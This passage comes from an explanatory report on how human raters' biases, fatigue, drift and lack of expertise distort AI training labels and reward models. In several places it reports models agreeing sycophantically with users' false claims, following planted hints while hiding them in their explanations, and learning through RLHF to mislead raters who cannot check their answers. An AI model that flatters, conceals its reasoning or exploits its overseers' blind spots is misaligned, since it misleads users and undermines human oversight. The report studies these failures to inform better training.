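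The researchers suggest that participants often answered the exam questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 70% right regardless of what the person knows, this strategy scores 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. That is higher than either would score alone, but the person hasn't caught a single mistake by examining the model's reasoning. As models learn more, people will be able to help on fewer questions. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, though, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations.

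### Agreement with the user

A rater may also prefer a reply that agrees with a user's false claim, either out of sympathy or because the rater believes the claim too. Unlike a label suggested on the rater's screen, the user's opinion is usually part of the prompt, so a reward model receives it as input and can learn to reward agreement.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that raters favour replies that agree with the user, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used 15,000 comparisons from dialogues that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and the researchers then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices when the others were equal. Agreement was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters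 preferred, though they also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a reply by more than about 6 percentage points, so the effects were modest.

Optimisation can magnify this preference, as it does the one for length. Shapira and colleagues, whose condition for a reward to favour agreement appeared earlier, also derived an exact formula for how the language model then changes:

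change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)].

Here A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects that belief. As before, r is the answer's score and β is the strength of optimisation. The covariance (Cov) and the average (E) are taken over the original model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than correcting ones. For example, suppose 20% of the original answers agree with the user and each scores half a point more than a correction. Agreement then rises to 29% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 4.

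Balancing the opinions in the data does not prevent this. If raters side equally with users who hold opposite views, the reward model learns to favour whichever view appears in the prompt.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when raters judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves. Someone who writes a prompt containing a misconception probably believes it and will tend to prefer a reply that confirms it. An independent rater is less likely to share the misconception. The researchers did not test this conjecture, but a later analysis is relevant to it.

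*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. Its judgments matched people's about 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user's claim, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

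| User's claim | Anthropic dialogues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is appropriate, because a reply should agree with a user who is right. Invalid claims are a better test of sycophancy, and raters' preferences on these differ widely between the collections. Chatbot Arena's visitors, who judge replies to their own prompts, strongly favoured replies that agreed with them when they were wrong, which fits the conjecture. Anthropic's raters also conducted the conversations they judged, but they were paid workers playing a user, so they may have cared less about being right. Community Alignment's raters, recruited in five countries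 for a study of differences in values, slightly preferred replies that corrected the user. But the collections also differ in their instructions, topics and AI models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own prompt.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from a dataset with many valid claims. This can happen even if raters make no mistakes. Suppose that 80% of users' claims are true and raters always prefer the correct reply. The agreeing reply then wins 80% of comparisons. A reward model that cannot check the claims will give agreement a bonus of about 1.4 points, even when the claim is false.

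A more capable reward model could check the claims instead of relying on this shortcut. But if raters really do side with mistaken users, training on their ratings would still push the model to reward agreement, as with confident tone.

A sycophantic answer alone does not prove that raters were biased, because the prompt can make a model more likely to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished models, with no rater involved, and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

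### When a model supplies the anchor

Training data often contain a reviewer's final label but not the suggestion that the reviewer saw. When the suggestion came from a model, its influence on the label is systematic rather than random, because the suggestion depends on the item's content. Another model can therefore learn to predict that influence from the content. This is especially easy for the model that made the suggestion, since it would probably give the same answer again.

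Suppose a model mislabels a recognisable fifth of all items, and people review its labels before developers use them to train it further. If reviewers accept 30% of the wrong labels, the error rate on those items falls to 30%, which is below the one-half threshold, so training can correct the model's mistakes. If they accept 70%, most of those labels stay wrong and the model learns to repeat its mistakes.

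The results from Schroeder and colleagues suggest that acceptance can be this high. The majority vote of unaided workers rejected 60% of GPT-4's labels. When workers saw the labels as suggestions, the majority vote rejected only 13% to 19%, so it must have accepted at least two-thirds of the labels it would have rejected otherwise. If the unaided workers were right about those labels, human review would have let most of GPT-4's mistakes through.

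Taking suggestions from a different model may not solve the problem. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of Llama 3.1, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when labels are missing or wrong. The two models matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the unaided workers (0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama), so they probably shared some of their disagreements with people.

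The same process can also pass on knowledge. Beck and colleagues trained new models on the students' labels and tested them on the expert-labelled tweets. Models trained on labels from students who had seen suggestions did at least as well as those trained on labels from unaided students, and sometimes better. The suggestions had come from a model trained on the experts' work, so the students' labels reflected some of the experts' judgment.

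Labels that people produce by reviewing a model's suggestions also distort tests, so a developer may find it hard to tell whether the model is gaining knowledge or repeating its mistakes. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, its F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers had not changed. Any mistake the workers had accepted now counted as correct.

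## Fatigue, drift and unstable answers

A rater may judge the same answer differently on two occasions even when it is presented identically. Tiredness can affect their judgment within a session, and their standards can drift over weeks. They may stop making an effort, whether or not they are tired, or they may never have had a settled opinion. It is rarely possible to identify the cause from the labels alone, but the causes produce different patterns. A break should reduce the effects of tiredness but not of drift. A careless rater will fail easy items as well as hard ones, and a rater without an opinion will waver mostly on questions that have no clear answer.

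### Tiredness within a session

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. Psychologists came to expect a similar decline in anyone who searches for rare targets. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) tested for this decline in 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. The experts chose their own pace and breaks. They detected as many cancers at the end of a run of 200 cases as at the beginning.

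Their decisions did change, however. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session but 3.24% by the 200th case, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In one part of the trial, two experts went through the same cases in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the later cases were not simply easier. The recall rate rose after a break, and rose more after a long one. Most of the avoided recalls were of women without cancer, so overall accuracy improved. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became more reluctant to report a cancer, without becoming better or worse at recognising one.

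The same reluctance could do harm elsewhere. In a Norwegian study they summarise, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but correct detections also fell by about 5%.

Smaller studies give mixed results. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which 40 readers looked for bone fractures before and after a day's work. The chance that they would rate a random image with a fracture as more suspicious than a random image without one fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. In *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, 23 readers' blinks grew longer as a session went on, which is a sign of fatigue, but their accuracy did not fall.

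Research on other professions is also divided. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts who had issued many forecasts that day were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb. But Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, found no such effect among the staff of a national medical advice line. They point out that most earlier studies searched existing records for patterns without choosing the analysis in advance.

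*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) is the large study closest to AI training data. It analysed about a million responses from 94 professional raters, who answered questions about photographs taken from cars, such as whether an object was a human being. Each answer took 0.9 seconds on average. Raters seem to have warmed up before they tired. The estimated odds that a rater would disagree with the majority fell for about the first hour and a half of continuous work, returned to their starting level after a little over three hours, and then kept rising.

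Differences between raters mattered more. A rater one standard deviation less reliable than average had more than three times the average odds of disagreeing with the majority. In a second dataset, with 18 raters, the link with hours worked was not statistically significant after accounting for differences between raters and between images. Comparing raters with the majority also cannot detect a mistake that most of them make when they are tired.

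### Drift over days and weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of labels becoming less reliable over time. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in a training round and seven batches. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would produce.

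The students also gave the same label in longer runs, which averaged about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training round and 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, though only two of the three students showed a consistent increase. The researchers interpret this as labelling on autopilot. But run length also depends on how common each label is. If labels come in random order, runs average 1.5 with three equally common labels and 2 with two, so a change in the mix of labels could explain an increase of this size.

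The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, 0.80 when they took between a minute and a day, and 0.65 when they took longer. Raters with fixed standards would agree equally well a month apart, so this pattern suggests that the students' standards changed. However, the gaps were also longest in the later batches, when the students had coursework deadlines and exams, so something else that changed may explain the lower agreement. The students also labelled some 900 tweets within a minute of one another, so they must have gone through the list almost in step. They may have been sitting together and talking, which would inflate agreement on those tweets.

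Tweet length made almost no difference to agreement. Most disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, a boundary that irony often blurs in Setswana political comment. A small change in a rater's standard would alter the most labels at this boundary.

Other raters have been steadier. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* by Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), two researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers and marked which ones annoyed them. To measure drift, the study showed each of them 80 earlier items again without telling them. The first rater gave the same label to 61 of the 80 and the second to 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and the first rater's changes went about equally in both directions.

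These figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they appear, because both raters found most uses acceptable and would often have repeated a label by chance. The hidden repeats also came within the same batch as the originals, so they could not detect a change between batches. The second rater's labels did change, from 5.6% of uses from 2026 papers marked annoying in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which the raters labelled on a different day. Tiredness would have produced a trend within batches, and there was none, so a change of standard seems more likely. The first rater reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and in a later set of papers marked 17.9% of such uses as annoying, up from 11.5%.

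### Low effort

Some raters barely read what they judge. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, discarded 151 of its 972 preference judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Such checks catch raters who click without reading, but are less likely to catch those who read just enough to pick the answer that looks more thorough.

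Speed is a poor sign of low effort, though developers sometimes treat it as one. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, found that workers spent much less time on the last statements in a task than on the first and tended to run fewer searches. They may have been tired or bored, but they may also have learned to check facts more efficiently. The mammogram experts became faster without missing more cancers. The Setswana students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they sped up most while agreement was still high. They labelled the tweets they disagreed on no faster than the others.

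### Answers without a settled opinion

Even a rested and careful rater may have no stable preference to report. In a 1964 study that Ghafouri and colleagues draw on, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a test of this with chatbot answers. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so in 17 of the 29 comparisons where they had originally called one answer only slightly better, which is not far from chance, and in 34 of the other 46. The numbers are small, but they support discarding weak preferences.

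Two very different situations could produce a repeat rate of 68%. Suppose a person chooses answer A with probability p each time, without remembering the first choice. The chance of choosing the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)².

Raters who repeat their own choice 68% of the time might have a moderately strong preference on every comparison, choosing the answer they prefer 80% of the time. They could also have fixed preferences on 36% of comparisons and flip a coin on the other 64%. A perfect model would predict 80% of their choices in the first case but only 68% in the second, so a reward model that agrees with raters about 70% of the time may already be close to the limit.

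How stable a rater's answers are depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were. When the same pair reappeared after a long delay with the responses in reverse order, raters gave scores highly consistent with their own earlier ones, although they often disagreed with one another. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality or harm.

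Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

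The typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, far above the 20% rate across all pairs. The raters who contributed the most pairs must therefore have been much more consistent than the rest.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, which about 100 people rated. The researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the pairs, so some of the differences in score were justified. The three equivalent pairs are a better test, and on these, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

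In PRISM, some people had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them by apparent cause:

| Apparent cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | A reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 by one person |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
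| Confusion or careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

These proportions describe only the cases where scores changed a lot, so they do not show how often raters lack opinions. The researchers also sorted the cases partly by content. They treated an unstable score for a routine greeting as a sign of no opinion because they saw little in a greeting to have an opinion about. But a rater might have found the greeting perfectly adequate without knowing whether that meant 50 or 100. If so, the rater's opinion was stable and only their use of the scale changed.

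Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness does not fully explain inconsistent ratings, because even people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently were sometimes inconsistent, and the inconsistencies varied with wording and subject. They also found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency between people, so developers cannot easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

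Inconsistent raters can affect a dataset's overall ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters rated content about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

This does not show that the new verdicts were better. A rater who scores every dangerous request between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent by 15 points, but one who uses the middle of the scale easily can. So the filter may have removed lenient raters as well as unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

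### What a model can learn from unstable labels

If tired raters click at random, their mistakes mostly average out, because an item usually contains no information about whether its rater was tired. But if they take a shortcut that depends on the answer, the model can learn it. Suppose half of all comparisons come from tired raters, who favor the longer of two equally good answers by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale, while rested raters choose evenly. Tired raters then pick the longer answer 73% of the time, and raters as a whole pick it about 62% of the time, so the reward model learns a bonus of about 0.47 points for the longer answer. It applies this bonus everywhere, including to subjects that only rested raters judged. People probably do take such shortcuts, as the analysts who fell back on rules of thumb did, but none of these studies measured how much tiredness increases a preference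 for length.

A model can also learn an effect of time if certain items tend to be rated late. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) found such an effect at a large American university, where work that teachers marked later in a sitting received lower scores and less polite comments. Georgetown University's summary of the study, *unintended consequences of order of grading*, gives the difference as 3 to 4 points out of 100. Students whose work was marked later also complained more about their marks. The researchers take this as evidence that marking got worse, although lower marks would cause more complaints in any case.

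The marking software listed students alphabetically by default. When teachers followed that order, students whose surnames began with A were eighth in line on average, and those whose surnames began with Z were fortieth. Work marked later got lower marks, so this order put students with surnames late in the alphabet at a disadvantage. When some teachers marked from Z to A, students with early surnames got the lower marks. A model trained on alphabetically marked work, with the names visible, could learn to mark down a student called Zhu. If teachers had marked in random order, surnames would not have predicted marks.

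The same could happen in AI training if a developer collects ratings of coding answers in spring and of medical answers in autumn, and the raters become stricter in between. A model trained on the scores would learn that medical answers are worse. Preference comparisons help somewhat, because a rater who has become stricter about everything marks down both answers to a prompt equally and still prefers the same one. They do not help when raters' tastes change. If raters grow tired of a particular phrase, as one of the "rather than" raters did, they will mark down answers that contain it in later comparisons, and a reward model can learn to do the same.

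In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could produce a shared error by shifting many raters' preferences in the same direction, but they present no data for this.

If people with no opinion answer at random, their answers average out. Opinions that people form on the spot are more of a problem, because the wording of an item can influence them and that wording is also part of the model's input. If one way of phrasing a dangerous request regularly strikes raters as less alarming, a model trained on their scores can learn to treat requests phrased that way as safer. The two reactor prompts show that wording can strongly affect one person. Researchers would need to check whether the same wording sways most raters in the same direction to know whether a model would learn the effect.

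## Errors from lack of expertise

A rested, careful rater can still mislabel an answer because they can't check it. They may lack the knowledge or the time, or be unable to see what the model did to produce the answer. Developers can pay for more time or show raters more of the model's work, but neither helps much if the rater doesn't know the subject.

### Knowledge, time and access

GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) compared experts and non-experts on four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web freely and typically spent more than half an hour on each question. Random guessing would have scored 25%. The gap is wider than it would be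 on ordinary requests, because the question writers were aiming for questions that non-experts could not answer even with a search engine.

Even raters who know the subject can miss errors when they have too little time. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) studied code reviewers from the pool of raters who helped train ChatGPT. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. The researchers attributed this mainly to the short time spent on each review, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

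In another of their experiments, reviewers had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a competition problem, and could not run either one. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder. The experiment restricted both their time and their ability to run the programs, so it can't show which restriction mattered more.

McAleese and colleagues also re-examined answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers who read its critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that had been called flawless. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and some reviewers may have believed critiques that were wrong. But if the critiques were mostly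 right, a second rater with the same training misses many of the mistakes that the first one missed.

Even an expert with unlimited time can misjudge a model's work if they can't see how it was done. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots 100 medical exam questions and added a hint that named one of the options. When the hint was wrong, the chatbots chose the option it named 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. A doctor could recognise that the answer was wrong, but couldn't tell from most of the explanations why the model gave it. Similarly, a rater who sees only a coding agent's final summary can't tell whether the agent ran the tests it describes.

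### Why these errors gather on hard items

A simple model shows when ignorance produces errors that survive averaging. Let v be the probability that a rater can verify which of two answers is right, and let a be the probability that the right answer also looks better to a rater who cannot. If raters who can verify always choose correctly, the error rate is

η(x) = (1 − v)(1 − a).

Suppose a rater can verify the right answer with probability v, and a rater who can't verify it still picks it with probability a. On an easy item, v might be 0.95 and a might be 0.8, so raters are wrong 1% of the time. On a hard item where the wrong answer is more appealing, v might be 0.2 and a might be 0.3, so they are wrong 56% of the time, which is above the one-half threshold. If raters who can't verify the answer guess at random, a is 0.5 and the error rate can't exceed one half. Lack of expertise therefore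 does lasting damage only when the wrong answer looks better to these raters than the right one.

Similarly, suppose that 34% of non-experts answer each GPQA question correctly. If the other 66% split evenly among the three wrong options, each gets 22%, and a model trained on the answers can still learn the right one. But if 40% of all non-experts choose the same wrong option, the model learns that option instead.

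Laypeople's judgments of what looks right are often biased in a consistent direction. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, participants repeatedly took advice to rest as a failure to act. They expected a consultation to end in treatment, and one asked why anyone would take time off work to be sent home without a tablet. Rest is the right advice for many minor illnesses, so raters with this expectation would consistently mark down good answers about them.

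Training models on human ratings can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made time-limited raters approve wrong answers more often, while hardly improving the models' accuracy.

### Experts and laypeople on the same answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions from an online health service. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each answer. The researchers then selected 30 answers the physicians considered accurate, 30 they had doubts about and 30 that doctors had written for the service. Each of 96 laypeople read ten of these without knowing the source. They called the accurate AI answers valid 95% of the time, the doubtful ones 87% of the time and the doctors' answers 81% of the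 time. The answers were of similar length, so length does not explain the result.

Laypeople noticed a difference between accurate and doubtful answers, but it was too small for a reward model to learn much from. The physicians' verdicts are also questionable, because they knew they were judging AI. Physicians who knew the source scored AI answers well below doctors' answers, while six others who did not scored the two about equally. Some answers labeled doubtful may therefore have been better than the label suggests.

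In a comparison of drug advice, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of training judged 70 answers from physicians and 70 from a chatbot:

| Evaluator | Chatbot answers with a wrong fact | Physician answers with a wrong fact | Prefers the physician's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 45.7% | 5.7% | 98.6% |
| Advanced | 32.9% | 7.1% | 97.1% |
| Expert | 55.7% | 17.1% | 100% |

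The expert reported the most wrong facts in both groups, but the advanced evaluator reported fewer than the beginner in the chatbot's answers, so detection did not improve steadily with training. All three still preferred the physician's answer almost every time. A rater can miss many of the mistakes and still choose the better answer if it is also better in ways the rater can see. Beginners are less likely to choose correctly when two polished answers differ only in one dosage.

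Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three chatbots' replies to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. The ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The groups were small and answered different questions, with physicians rating accuracy and laypeople rating trust and clarity. But the ChatGPT result suggests that training a model on laypeople's ratings could make its replies simpler but somewhat less accurate.

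A layperson who prefers a chatbot's advice to a professional's has not necessarily made a mistake. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people who did not know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers' advice. Salinas et al. (2026) had sixteen US law professors write and answer 40 questions on contract law, then judge 2,918 anonymous comparisons between human and AI answers. The professors rated the AI answers far above those of their peers. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers had matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the professors weren't just rewarding longer answers. The two studies used different tasks, but the professors' ratings make it harder to treat the laypeople's preference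 as an error, such as falling for fluent text.

Some tasks need little special knowledge. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 German TikTok items for hate speech without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

Developers who need experts can't always rely on self-reported expertise. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" was singular or plural in a text. Crowd workers who claimed expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Local students who had relevant training but were not native speakers were right 80.8% of the time. The recruitment platform probably didn't make clear that "expertise" meant expertise in linguistics.

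Experts can also lack the knowledge to judge questions just outside their specialty. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reconsidered their disagreements with a model about which parts of a research report were relevant. They adopted the model's judgment more often when the topic was close to their specialty than when it was within it. The study covered only ten questions in each group, and some of the changes may have been corrections. Still, a chemist who judges answers about a neighbouring branch of chemistry may defer to the model, and the model's opinion would then be recorded as an expert's.

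### When the experts are wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. The best agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to have failed several of them. When the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the corrections, the agent's answer was right in each of these cases, bringing its total to 49 of the 50 problems.

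A larger audit found the same problem in older tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks built from existing exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the model in only 4 of 152 cases. Many of the others were automatic grading errors. For example, one program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, an equal expression.

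Automatic grading explains less of the problem with CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions written by experts in condensed matter physics. The auditors repaired the wording or reference answer of 29 questions and discarded one. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading method. Many repairs added an assumption the author had left unstated, so the number of repairs overstates how often the experts got the physics wrong.

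These audits concentrated on answers that graders had rejected, so they were good at finding correct answers marked wrong but much less likely to find wrong answers marked right. Both kinds of error matter for training, because a model graded against a faulty solution learns from the fault when it is rewarded for matching it, and loses reward when it finds the right answer instead.

Models can learn an expert's general attitudes more easily than isolated slips. A lost minus sign in a long calculation has little connection with other problems, so a model might memorise the resulting answer but couldn't predict the next slip. But if physicians mark down answers they know to be from AI, a reward model trained on their ratings can learn to penalise the typical style of AI answers, even if it isn't told which answers came from AI.

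A model can also learn its raters' school of thought. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their ratings cannot reconcile. A developer who happened to hire mostly from one school would teach the model that school's approach as though it were the correct one.

### Whether a model can learn what raters miss

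Suppose raters can check 80% of comparisons and choose the better answer in 95% of those. In the other 20%, they choose a plausible wrong answer 70% of the time. A reward model that always favours the correct answer with the same confidence has an average log loss of at least 0.47. A reward model that also identifies the comparisons raters can't check and predicts which answer they will prefer can reduce its loss to 0.28, so training favours a model that learns the limits of raters' knowledge.

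To fully exploit raters' lack of expertise, a model needs information about the subject, what laypeople believe about it, and what they can verify. This is much more demanding than counting words and amounts to the human simulator described earlier. Tests of how well large models predict human judgments showed that they have part of this information.

Two comparisons suggest that models' judgments may be closer to laypeople's than to experts'. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) asked language models legal questions that earlier researchers had asked laypeople and legal professionals from elite law schools. Most models' answers were closer to the laypeople's. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which crowd workers and experts judged the same pairs of answers. All three AI judges tested agreed with the crowd workers' majority more often than with the experts' majority,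 by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

Disagreement between experts could also explain the second result. The two experts assigned to an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, and any judge will agree less often with labels that are partly arbitrary. A model that resembles laypeople also can't necessarily predict when they will be wrong, because that requires representing the lay view and the correct one separately.

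*Whose Gold?* also found that AI models ranked in exactly the same order whether experts or crowd workers supplied the labels, so a developer might not notice the difference between the two groups. But reward models learn from individual comparisons, so errors that cancel out in a ranking of whole models can still make a reward model wrong about a particular subject.

A reward model can learn some of these errors without a human simulator. If laypeople regularly prefer answers that recommend a medicine, the model can learn to score answers higher when they name one. This shortcut is as easy to learn as a preference for lists, but it will not help the model predict laypeople's errors in law or engineering.

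### Training only on what people can check

Developers could train only on items that raters can judge and hope that the model applies what it learns to harder ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. In the example above, dropping the unchecked 20% of comparisons removes the advantage of predicting raters' misconceptions. A human simulator would still fit the remaining labels, but it should do badly on hard questions because it would answer them as a layperson would.

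The first results were encouraging. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The same year, Sun and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on easy problems did not necessarily improve on harder ones, but that reward models trained on easy problems could judge answers to harder ones. The result about reward models is more relevant to RLHF, where a reward model scores answers that no rater has checked.

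Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested the idea in finer detail. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six datasets from the results of thousands of language models. Their formula has the same shape as Bradley and Terry's:

P(correct) = σ(θ − β),

where θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. They sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and with large gaps some models did worse than they had before training.

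These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. The training method seems to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on simpler planning tasks and tested them on tasks with more steps. Every method except ordinary fine-tuning improved performance on the harder tasks, and reinforcement learning worked best.

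The same study found a more serious limit: training brought almost no benefit and sometimes did harm when the procedure stayed the same but the task represented it differently. Items that raters can't check may also differ in this way from items they can. A rater who can check a ten-line program may be unable to judge a design for a large system, which differs from a short program in kind as well as length.

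Even when skills learned on easy problems transfer to harder ones, training on hard problems may work better. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the two hardest of five difficulty levels outperformed those trained on easier levels at every level of difficulty. But those hard problems came with correct answers, which a developer doesn't have if its raters can't check hard items.

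Results in practice may be better than those Kordi and colleagues obtained, because their difficulty levels reflect what is hard for language models rather than for people. In most of the datasets, these levels had little or no relation to human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or experts' ratings. Many questions that raters can't check may therefore be no harder for a model than the ones they can. But where questions that people find easy are hard for models, the difference in difficulty could be larger than it looks to people.

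A developer without experts has to choose between correct labels on easy items and laypeople's labels on hard ones, but none of these studies compared the two.

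## Dawid-Skene models and errors that raters share

When developers can't check labels themselves, they often collect several for each item and use the majority label. This gives experts and careless raters equal weight. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, can often distinguish them without any known answers, because raters who are usually right tend to agree with one another. But raters who share a mistake also agree with one another, so the model can infer that their wrong label is correct.

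### How the model works

Dawid and Skene estimated how often each observer made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). In their model, every item has a hidden true label, and every rater has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each label for each true class. For example, a dentist's matrix might show that they report decay on 80% of X-rays of decayed teeth and on 10% of X-rays of healthy ones. The model also includes the share of items in each class, written π. Its main assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is fixed, one rater's label gives no information about another's.

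If the matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each possible true label k:

P(k) ∝ π(k) × C₁(k, y₁) × C₂(k, y₂) × …

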